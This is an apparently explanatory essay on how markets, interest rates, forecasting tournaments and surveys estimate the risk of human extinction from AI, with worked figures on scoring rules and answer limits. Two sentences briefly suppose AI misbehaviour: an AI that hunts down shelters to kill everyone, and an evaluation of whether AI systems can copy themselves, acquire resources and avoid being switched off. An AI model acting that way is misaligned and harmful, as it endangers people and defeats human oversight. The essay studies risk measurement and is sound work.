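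This method is much more sensitive to small probabilities than a prepaid bet, because survival is worth far more than a bet's repayment. But the ratio gives the probability multiplied by the value of protection. A buyer who would pay $10 million for protection and sees a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster would also pay 1.2 resort tickets. Comparing ratios avoids some of this difficulty. Hanson proposed tickets valid only if a government adopts a particular policy, and others valid only if it doesn't. A lower ratio with the policy than without it would suggest that traders think the policy makes disaster less likely.

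Ticket prices also depend on the supply of places and the chance that holders can't reach the refuge in time or that its managers turn them away. A commenter on the original post predicted that people in power would confiscate the tickets. Hanson replied to such worries that traders need only a substantial chance of admission, and that broken promises would distort the comparison between policies only if they were more likely under one policy than another.

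The scheme works poorly for AI catastrophes because a refuge ticket has extra value only in disasters that the refuge helps people survive. A sealed mine might protect against a pandemic started with AI's help. It would offer little protection from an AI system that set out to kill everyone and could search for shelters, or from one that was still in control when the food ran out, which would take four years in Hanson's example. If traders thought an AI catastrophe was likely but the refuge would not help, a refuge ticket would trade for one resort ticket, just as if they saw no danger.

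Futarchy is Hanson's idea of choosing policies by betting market. In *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues more generally that markets in existential risk do little to correct people who underestimate the risk. Traders who greatly overestimate it lose money year after year, but those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, a trader who estimates it at 1 in a million will wait 10,000 years on average to be proved wrong. Even then, the trader suffers for the error only if the refuge honours its tickets and people outside fare worse. Armstrong suggests markets in survivable near misses, such as nuclear or biotechnology accidents, which happen often enough that traders would lose money for either kind of error.

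### Reading the risk from interest rates

Sumner's mortgage comparison also works in reverse. If every long-term loan is a bet that the world will survive, people who expect extinction should want to borrow more and save less, and interest rates should rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in early 2023 and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They start from a standard equation called the Ramsey rule,

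r = ρ + g/σ,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, including the risk that they won't be alive, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to let their consumption vary over time.

With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would rise to 31%. A chance P of extinction within T years raises ρ, and therefore the annual real rate, by about −ln(1 − P)/T. For a 30-year bond, the additions are as follows.

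| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Addition to the annual real rate |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.01 percentage points |
| 3% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 |

The 30-year US real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors did not assign a high probability to explosive growth or extinction within the next 30 to 50 years, or the market was badly wrong. That conclusion does not establish whether the risk is 0.4% or 3%, because that difference would move the rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

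The argument assumes that investors look decades ahead and save less when they expect to die. Chow and colleagues found almost no direct evidence on existential risk and interest rates, so they relied mainly on studies of individuals. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more and spend more on education. People who learned earlier that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die early, but a personal diagnosis is much more definite than a disputed forecast about AI. Someone who fears extinction may also keep saving, because they will need the money if they survive.

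Catastrophes that leave survivors can lower interest rates rather than raise them, because people who expect to live through a disaster but lose much of their wealth have a reason to save more beforehand. The effects on interest rates of fearing extinction and of fearing a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity could therefore cancel out.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, show that in their model extinction ("doom") and growth fast enough to end scarcity ("bliss") affect asset prices in exactly the same way. An extra dollar becomes worthless in both cases, so a high interest rate can't show which one investors expect.

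Faster growth might not raise interest rates. The 2023 paper by Chow and colleagues lists several exceptions. Rates can fall if AI makes future incomes much less certain. They may not respond to growth if people care only about their consumption relative to others', or if new products keep extra money as valuable as before. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls almost to zero. Extinction risk would still push rates up in most of these cases, but other effects of AI could keep rates low and hide a real extinction risk.

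The revised version of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* examines US bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading companies released AI models. Long-term yields fell after the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. Yields should have risen if investors had taken the releases as signs of faster growth or greater danger.

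Under the simplest model, the average release lowered either investors' annual probability of doom or bliss by 0.098 percentage points or their expected consumption growth by 0.049 points. The first reading is hard to believe because, over 30 releases, the reductions in annual probability would total almost 3 percentage points, more than the entire 30-year real rate at the end of 2022. Other news would have had to keep raising the probability between releases.

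Andrews and Farboodi accept that other explanations are possible. Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would raise tax revenue much more than government spending, making US government debt safer and lowering its yield. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt. On this account, yields fell because investors were optimistic about AI, not because of extinction risk.

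Interest rates have nevertheless risen since 2022. In a Mercatus Center interview recorded in March 2026, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. He said the method could rule out only extreme scenarios within a short time, and that even 5% growth would be hard to detect.

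Economists disagree about what has driven the increase. Investors quoted by Robertson blame heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) quotes a JPMorgan strategist who thinks investors may expect a productivity boom. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) blames government deficits, because a sharp fall in AI shares in November had almost no effect on long-term yields. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines the natural rate, which is the short-term real rate expected once temporary shocks have passed. This rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around AI releases. News about government finances accounted for only about a fifth of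 the rise.

The 30-year real rate rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to about 3% in August 2026. If extinction risk explained the whole increase, investors would have priced in roughly an additional one in three chance of extinction within 30 years, but if government borrowing explained it, they would have priced in no additional risk. Nobody can yet tell from the interest rate alone which explanation is right.

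## Scoring forecasters against each other and against nearer events

Interest rates and bets reflect credit risk, taxes and economic growth as well as the risk of extinction. To isolate the extinction risk better, an organiser can ask forecasters directly and pay them based on something everyone will soon know, such as another group's answers or the outcomes of events due within a few years.

### Predicting another group's answers

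Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, *Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021).

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records and splits them into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Everyone predicts the median answer of the other group.
3. The organiser works out both medians and pays each forecaster more the closer they came, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance.
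4. The pooled answers become the estimate.

Scoring forecasters against each other works even for questions that resolve in 2100 or never, because the payment depends only on forecasts the organiser already has. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if forecasters all expect each other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on.

Forecasters scored against each other could also agree on a number that isn't their best estimate. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. A quick search suggests 100 million, while serious modelling suggests 500 million. If all three do the modelling and answer 500 million, nobody gains by changing their answer. The same is true if all three answer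 100 million, or if all three answer 0 without doing any research.

One person who reliably does the work can rule out the lazy answers. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number, only 500 million can win. For AI risk, the expectation of reaching the same number is doubtful, because the medians of the AI experts and the superforecasters still differed by a factor of eight after four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament.

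Forecasters also have a reason to leave out anything they think the other group doesn't know. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%.

Scoring forecasters against each other is a bigger problem when they have all seen the same number. In the paper's model, forecasters care partly about the truth and partly about the prize, so they report a weighted average of their own estimate and what they expect others to say. These are equal in the model, so honest reporting is the best strategy, but only because the model assumes that forecasters start with no shared information.

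Suppose instead that everyone on a panel has read the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI. One member's own research points to 0.1%. This forecaster trusts both figures equally and so believes 1%, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The others haven't seen the research, so the forecaster should expect their answers to be closer to 10%. If everyone reasons this way and cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth, adding the shared figure to the model makes this forecaster's best report 6.6%. If they care only about the prize, they can all settle on 10%.

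### Two experiments

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned people to three groups, each with five $100 prizes. The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the average of the group whose prizes were awarded at random, and lower is better.

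| Who won the prizes | People | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Those closest to the outcomes | 423 | −0.53 |
| Those closest to a panel of superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Five people drawn at random | 433 | −0.34 |

People who tried to predict the superforecasters' answers were as accurate as people who tried to predict the outcomes, and both groups beat those with no incentive to be accurate. But the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that people can predict the answers of a group that is trying to predict outcomes. It doesn't test two groups that try only to predict each other's answers, which is what an organiser has to rely on for questions about extinction.

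It didn't test small probabilities either. Participants gave the values that they thought each outcome had a 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95% chance of falling below, so none of their answers concerned a chance smaller than 5%. The reciprocal group did slightly worse than the outcome group on a measure that used all five values (−0.51 against −0.61). This is weak evidence about their tails, because the measure added up the squared distances between the five values and the outcome, so someone who entered their best guess five times would expect a better result than someone who honestly spread the values out.

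In a second study, in the summer of 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters each tried to predict the other team's estimates. The 22 forecasters estimated US Covid deaths in 2020 and 2021, with and without policies such as a federal mask mandate. The teams never communicated, but they ranked 13 policy options in much the same order by estimated lives saved in 2020 (rank correlation 0.83).

They also shared some large errors. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

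In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 respondents admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They estimated the average difference at 15%, which is small compared with the errors the two teams shared.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament applied reciprocal scoring to extinction itself. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts worked through four stages.

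1. Each forecaster answered alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise their answers.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, and people revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made its final changes.

Every participant estimated the chance of catastrophe and extinction from several causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Participants also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-term questions, on subjects such as the cost of the largest AI training run. They explained their answers at every stage, writing more than 5 million words in total.

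The experts were far from a random sample of their fields. Readers of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that pays a lot of attention to existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered between $2,000 and $10,000 per person, depending on engagement and accuracy. The organisers put money in escrow to pay bonuses for short-run questions in 2024 and 2030, calculated with a proper scoring rule. They also gave prizes for good explanations.

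For long-run questions, each forecaster gave three numbers: their own belief and their predictions of what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the long-run forecasts as incentivised. But Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that only the predictions of other people's answers were rewarded, and that the main published figures are the forecasters' own beliefs. The prizes may have encouraged people to research the questions, but they gave nobody a direct reason to report a particular belief.

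The medians for AI were as follows.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is 8 times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters'. According to the tournament paper by Karger and colleagues, neither group materially changed the other's views.

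Experts did enter very small numbers on the percentage form. For extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, experts and superforecasters both gave about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. This is some evidence that the experts' 3% for AI was higher than the lowest number they felt comfortable entering. But scientists have estimated how often large asteroids hit the Earth, which gives forecasters a small number to start from, and there is no similar estimate for AI.

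### Were the best predictors of others right about the risk?

Forecasters who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risks. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts, which was only five people, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% among all AI experts.

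One possible reason is that good forecasters are good at both tasks, in which case the lower figures deserve more weight. Hadshar suggests instead that superforecasters may know one another's opinions, since they are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together. They earned higher reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts.

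The scale used to measure the errors can also produce such a pattern. Suppose two forecasters, one who believes 0.01% and one who believes 20%, each assume that everyone agrees with them, and the organiser compares each figure with both group medians, 0.38% and 3%. The worried forecaster's total penalty is about 74 times the sceptic's in squared percentage points, but in squared logarithms the sceptic's is more than twice the worried forecaster's. Which forecaster seems to understand other people's views better therefore depends on the scale, although neither knows anything about those views.

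Real forecasters probably do rely on their own beliefs when predicting other people's forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that people who were very concerned about AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk. If the tournament measured distance in percentage points, it would have penalised those overestimates much more than the sceptics' underestimates.

Predicting a consensus well is evidence of good judgement about AI only if the consensus is well informed. In 2022 nobody could check whether the consensus on extinction risk was well informed, and we still can't.

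### What reciprocal scoring does to the bounds

Reciprocal scoring solves the payment problem because the organiser can pay within days, and pays the same amount whether or not a catastrophe follows. Forecasters therefore have no reason to lower their answers because they might not live to collect, or to adjust them for other stakes they have in the outcome.

Scoring forecasters on how well they predict another group's median can also reward care with small probabilities far better than scoring them on outcomes. When the score depends on outcomes and has a range of $1,000, a forecaster who reports zero instead of 1 in 10,000 loses at most 10 cents on average. The organiser is certain to see the other group's median, so the payment can depend on how far a prediction is from it on a logarithmic scale. Suppose answers can run from 1 in 10 million to certainty, and the penalty is proportional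 to the squared distance, with a maximum of $1,000. A forecaster who predicts 1 in a million when the median is 1 in 10,000 then loses $82.

Scoring by squared distance in percentage points loses this advantage. If the median is 0.4%, predicting 3% brings a penalty of 0.0007, the same as the expected loss from that error under the Brier score, or about 70 cents out of $1,000. This scale also encourages uncertain forecasters to give higher answers. For someone who thinks the median is equally likely to be 0.01% or 3%, the best answer is 1.5%, compared with 0.17% on a logarithmic scale.

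When forecasters are scored on predicting another group's answers, no scoring formula can correct a distortion in those answers. In the public surveys, the median estimate of the risk of AI extinction was 2% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 30 million when they answered in the form "1 in X". A forecaster paid to predict the percentage group's median should answer 2%, even if they know exactly how the format changes people's answers. Limits on what the group can report have the same effect. If its members can't enter anything below 1%, a forecaster who knows that they all believe the risk is 1 in 10,000 still earns the most by predicting 1%.

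The choice of target group matters for the same reason. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that someone paid to predict a random New Yorker's view of a complex topic might just answer 50%.

An organiser could randomly assign half the target group to each form and pay forecasters to predict both medians. The difference between the medians would measure the effect of the form, and the predictions would show whether skilled forecasters anticipate it.

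### Checking forecasters against the next few years

In their 2022 tournament proposal, Karger and colleagues call measures based on other people's judgements a "silver standard" and recommend checking them against events. They would pair every long-run question with a reciprocal one and collect early indicators of each danger that resolve within a few years. People who forecast the indicators well might then deserve more trust when they forecast the danger itself.

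The tournament has produced the first test of this idea, using the 38 of its 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations on those questions, which was not statistically significant.

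Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
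| QuALITY, reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four questions were independent, their outcomes would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But one surprise, that AI improved faster than people expected, could explain all four. If they are treated as a single question, with average probabilities of 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the other group, the outcome favours the experts by only 2.5 to 1.

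Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology, and in this case their optimism made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

The superforecasters' mistake about the speed of AI progress doesn't translate directly into a higher risk of extinction. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated that risk assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The median rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who responded, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. A superforecaster who took the benchmark results as proof that AGI would arrive by 2070 would raise their estimate about fourfold and still be well below the experts. Much of the disagreement is about what happens after AGI arrives. For example, experts gave a 25% chance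 that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 to 3%.

Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about any of the long-run risks. This weakens the case for trusting the low risk estimates of the people who best predicted other forecasters' answers. If general forecasting skill explained those estimates, people who forecast short-run events accurately should also have tended to give low estimates.

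But 38 questions are a weak test. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assume either that nothing changes or that current trends continue, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Someone can do well on such questions without being good at anticipating a sudden break with the past, such as extinction.

More questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

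### Conditional trees

An organiser can ask forecasters how the answer to a near-term question would change their minds about extinction, instead of hoping that the question is relevant. In a conditional tree, forecasters start with an event that will resolve soon, then give the probability of later events if it happens and if it doesn't.

In an example from the 2022 proposal by Karger and colleagues, the tree starts with a 50% chance that AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030, as measured by a benchmark. The next question is whether world output will grow by more than 15% in a year by 2045, and the last is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

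| Strong at software by 2030? | Growth above 15% by 2045? | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes (45%) | 20% |
| Yes | No (55%) | 8% |
| No | Yes (10%) | 5% |
| No | No (90%) | 1% |

Multiplying the probabilities along each branch and adding the results gives an overall risk of 7.4%. By 2030 the forecaster would know which half of the tree applied, and the risk would become either 13.4% or 1.4%. Their proposal contrasts this with a tree that starts with whether the Red Sox win the World Series, where either answer would leave the risk at 7.4%.

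Karger and colleagues grade a question by its evidence ratio, which is

|mean of p(X given A) − mean of p(X given not A)| / (ε + average standard deviation).

X is the catastrophe, A is the nearer event, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The standard deviation measures how much forecasters disagree within each branch. A high ratio means that learning whether A happens would change forecasters' estimates a lot and that they agree on what the new estimates would be.

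The ratio uses percentage points, so it undervalues changes near zero. Moving a sceptic from 0.1% to 1% counts for slightly less than moving a worried forecaster from 25% to 26%. An organiser could calculate the ratio from log odds instead, so that a tenfold change in a small risk counts as a large one.

Forecasting Research Institute researchers brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk to search for informative questions. One group put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. Participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the groups began about 25 percentage points apart, and that the best question they found that would resolve by 2030 could be expected to narrow the gap by only about one point.

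One question was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said a "yes" would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. This rise is less than one percentage point, but it would shrink the ratio between the two groups' estimates from 250 to 25 if the worried group stayed at 25%. However, the sceptics thought a "yes" had only a 1% chance, so they expected their estimate to end up roughly where it started on either scale.

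The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a broader set of bad outcomes from AI within the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. These outcomes included extinction, and the loss of at least half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. Because the definitions differ, these figures aren't directly comparable with those for 2100. But they suggest that much of the disagreement is about timing, and that a single question with a 2100 deadline makes it look like disagreement about whether AI is dangerous at all.

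### Markets that settle on their own forecast

A prediction market normally needs an outcome before it can pay anyone. A self-resolving market pays people according to its own final forecast. Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen have designed one in which forecasters report in turn, after seeing the earlier reports, and the market may stop at random after any of them. If the final forecast is q, a forecaster who reported r receives a score based on

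q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r).

This is the log score with q in place of the outcome. Suppose the later forecasters are honest and know everything an earlier forecaster knew, and more. If the earlier forecaster believes p, they can't tell which way the new information will move the forecast, so they expect q to equal p on average. Their expected score is then the same as under the ordinary log score, so they do best by reporting p.

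Taking turns helps with the problem of the published 10%, because a forecaster who sees an earlier report of 1% can infer that somebody found a reason to go below 10%. When two groups answer at the same time, a forecaster's private research has no effect on the other group.

But the incentive to be precise near zero is as weak as under the ordinary log score. The design also pays the last few people a flat fee, so it relies on them to be honest without being rewarded for it. And if everyone expects the market to finish at 2%, reporting 2% pays best whatever the evidence. This is the same problem as with the lazy answers available to Anna, Bob and Charlie.

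### Rewarding experts on a standing panel

Organizers of expert panels on AI face the same choices when they ask about outcomes nobody can check. The Forecasting Research Institute has run panels on AI progress and on biological risks from language models, and in 2025 it announced one that would question experts repeatedly. Organizers of a repeated panel can pay members for near-term forecasts as they resolve, but members still need another reason to forecast extinction risk carefully.

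The tournament doesn't pay forecasters for stating their own beliefs, but does pay them for predicting other people's answers. This is a sensible starting point because a forecaster who disagrees with everyone can say so without losing money. The organiser should measure the predictions on a logarithmic scale and collect them before anyone sees the group's answers. Participants in a Delphi study see those answers after the first round, so a prize for predicting the median in later rounds would mostly reward copying it.

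## Checking a published estimate for the marks of a bound

Organisers usually publish enough about the form, the score and the payments behind an estimate for a reader to work out which bounds could have moved it. A reader can therefore usually check a report that experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 5%.

1. Find the exact question and the answer format. Note whether respondents filled in a box, moved a slider or chose from a list, whether their answers had to add up to 100%, and which examples they saw first.
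2. Find the lowest and highest answers the form accepted. If it accepted everything from 0 to 100%, note the smallest easy answer above zero, which is usually 1%.
3. Find out whether anyone scored the answers, with which formula, and whether the organiser capped the penalties.
4. Find out who received money or points, what they had to do to get them, and whether they could still collect after a catastrophe.
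5. Find out how the organiser combined the answers, and how they treated answers of exactly 0.
6. Plot the individual answers on a logarithmic scale, and count the zeros separately.

The clearest sign of a limit in the plot is a cluster of answers at the lowest permitted number. It includes people who believed the true value was lower and anyone who chose that number to get a better score, and the two groups look the same in the plot.

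Clusters of estimates at 1, 5 and 10% are normal, because most people round. A gap between 0 and 1% is harder to interpret. People may have been thinking in whole percentages, or perhaps nobody believed the risk was that low. Checking the same people's estimates for a much rarer danger helps. The 2022 tournament's experts, for example, entered far smaller numbers for asteroids and other natural causes than for AI.

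### Five people and three averages

Suppose five people believe that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1% and 20%. An organiser could summarise their answers with the median, the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean, which averages the answers on a logarithmic scale. The table shows how each summary changes if the form sets a minimum answer and everyone whose estimate is lower enters that minimum.

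| Summary | No limit | Lowest entry 0.1% | Lowest entry 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean | 0.03% | 0.46% | 1.8% |
| Arithmetic mean | 4.20% | 4.26% | 4.80% |

A lower limit can raise the arithmetic mean by at most the limit times the share of people who hit it. Here that is 0.1% times three fifths, or 0.06 percentage points. The median doesn't change unless at least half of the people hit the limit, so the limit didn't affect a published median that is above it. The geometric mean changes if even one person hits the limit.

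Zeros cause a different problem. If the three lowest people enter 0, the arithmetic mean is still 4.2%, but the median and the geometric mean are both 0. Analysts sometimes replace zeros with a tiny number so that they can take logarithms, but the geometric mean then depends more on the number they choose than on the five people's answers. Replacing each zero with 1 in a million gives a geometric mean of 0.007%, while 1 in a quadrillion gives about 3 in 10 billion.

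The arithmetic mean's stability is no reason to trust it more, because the person who said 20% accounts for 95% of it. If they had said 2%, the mean would have been 0.6%. The arithmetic mean is the right summary for someone who thinks each of the five people is equally likely to be right and wants to calculate expected deaths. The median describes the typical opinion. The geometric mean treats a tenfold disagreement the same way in either direction, which makes it a poor choice when many answers are at the limit. Organisers can spare readers this choice by publishing every answer, or at least the median, the arithmetic mean and the share of answers at each limit.

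Limits at the top of the scale have the same effect on estimates from people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Suppose five people believe 99.9999%, 99.999%, 99.99%, 99% and 80%, and the highest permitted entry is 99.9%. The median falls from 99.99% to 99.9%, which makes survival look ten times as likely. The arithmetic mean falls only from 95.80% to 95.74%.

The geometric mean of the probabilities hardly changes either, from 95.44% to 95.39%, but only because 99.9% and 99.99% are almost the same number. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, which is equally sensitive at both ends of the scale, raises the chance of survival from about 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 210. An analyst who wants a geometric mean for a panel that includes both sceptics and people like Yampolskiy should therefore use the geometric mean of the odds.

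### What the tournament's medians hide

Participants in the 2022 tournament could enter probabilities as small as they liked, and their individual answers are public. Eighty-eight superforecasters estimated the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. Their median answer was 0.38%, so on an ordinary graph the lower half of the answers forms a clump next to zero. On a logarithmic graph the clump spreads out. The highest answer is 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer.

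That figure depends on two people's answers, so percentiles describe the spread better. Among the experts and superforecasters combined, excluding seven who answered exactly 0, the 5th percentile was about 1 in a million and the 95th was 37%. The ratio between them is still about 400,000.

Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, but two gave far lower ones. Their answers for extinction by 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude. Answers from 15 specialists in general existential risk stayed within one or two orders of magnitude for 2100 but also varied enormously for 2030.

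A small group's median can also move a lot by chance. For the tournament's medians, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* quotes 95% confidence intervals of 0.10 to 0.75% for the superforecasters and 0.49 to 10% for the AI experts. Some of the gap between 0.38% and 3% could therefore be due to which experts happened to take part.

The tournament's results also show when a limit would have mattered. The table gives the ratio of the AI experts' median for AI extinction to the superforecasters' median, first as published and then as it would have been if the form had set a minimum answer.

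| Extinction by | As published | Lowest entry 0.1% | Lowest entry 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| 2050 | 37 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 2100 | 8 | 8 | 3 |

With Metaculus' limit of 0.1%, the two groups would have appeared to agree completely about 2030, even though their medians differed 200-fold. The same limit would not have changed either median for 2100. A reader with little time should therefore check the estimates with the nearest deadlines first, because those are usually the lowest.

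### AI researchers and the 2026 expert panel

*Thousands of AI Authors* reports a survey of 2,778 researchers from October 2023. Each researcher answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts, which runs the survey, repeated it in 2024 but has said only that those results are "coming soon".

| Cause named in the question | People | Median | Share who said at least 10% |
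|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

For another question, all respondents had to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", a median of 5% and a mean of 9%.

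The survey had no scoring, and it offered every participant $50 or an equivalent reward whatever they answered. Penalty caps, contests and payments that depend on survival therefore can't have affected the results. On the three extinction questions, people entered their own numbers, and the researchers discarded only two answers below 0 or above 100. Only the percentage format could still have distorted the answers, along with the requirement on the fourth question that they add up to 100%. Someone who thinks the worst outcome has a 1 in 10,000 chance would have to enter 0.01% and then take that hundredth of a percentage point from another outcome.

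AI Impacts doubts that people who say 5% really mean something far smaller. It argues that someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to give a whole number would enter 0 or 1%, and that it is hard to see why they would enter 5%. It accepts that many entries of 0 and 1% may stand for tiny fractions, but says these hardly affect the median or the mean.

On the question with five outcomes, 42% of researchers gave the worst outcome a probability below 5%. Even if all of them had entered 1% but meant zero, correcting their answers to zero would lower the mean only from 9% to about 8.6% and leave the median at 5%.

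This deals with rounding, but the percentage format might also have influenced how large an answer people gave. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of college graduates, changing the answer format lowered the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from 2% to 1 in 30 million, so people who answer in percentages may give vastly smaller estimates when asked differently. AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one study that found this effect. It adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who hadn't, whereas their estimates should have been lower if reflection corrected an inflated number. This comparison is weak evidence, because people who find the danger plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it. The format may have raised the researchers' 5%, but nobody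 knows by how much.

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the second question should get a lower answer than the first. The clustering of answers at round numbers explains why its median was twice as high. The share of people who said at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%, but that was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. A four-point difference between two random groups would arise by chance about one time in ten.

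A heap of answers at one value can also hide a real change in opinion. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the share of researchers who gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. The 2023 survey invited authors from more conferences, but those who had published at the two original ones had opinions very similar to those of the whole sample.

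The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports more recent expert figures from a survey of the institute's standing panel in May and June 2026. Panelists estimated the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two assumptions about how fast AI progresses up to 2030. The median expert answered as follows.

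| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A median of 0.08% means that about half of the experts answered below 0.1%, so neither a lower limit of 0.1% nor a habit of answering in whole percentages can have raised this median. The other five medians are all round numbers, and a small shift in opinion could change any of them a lot or not at all.

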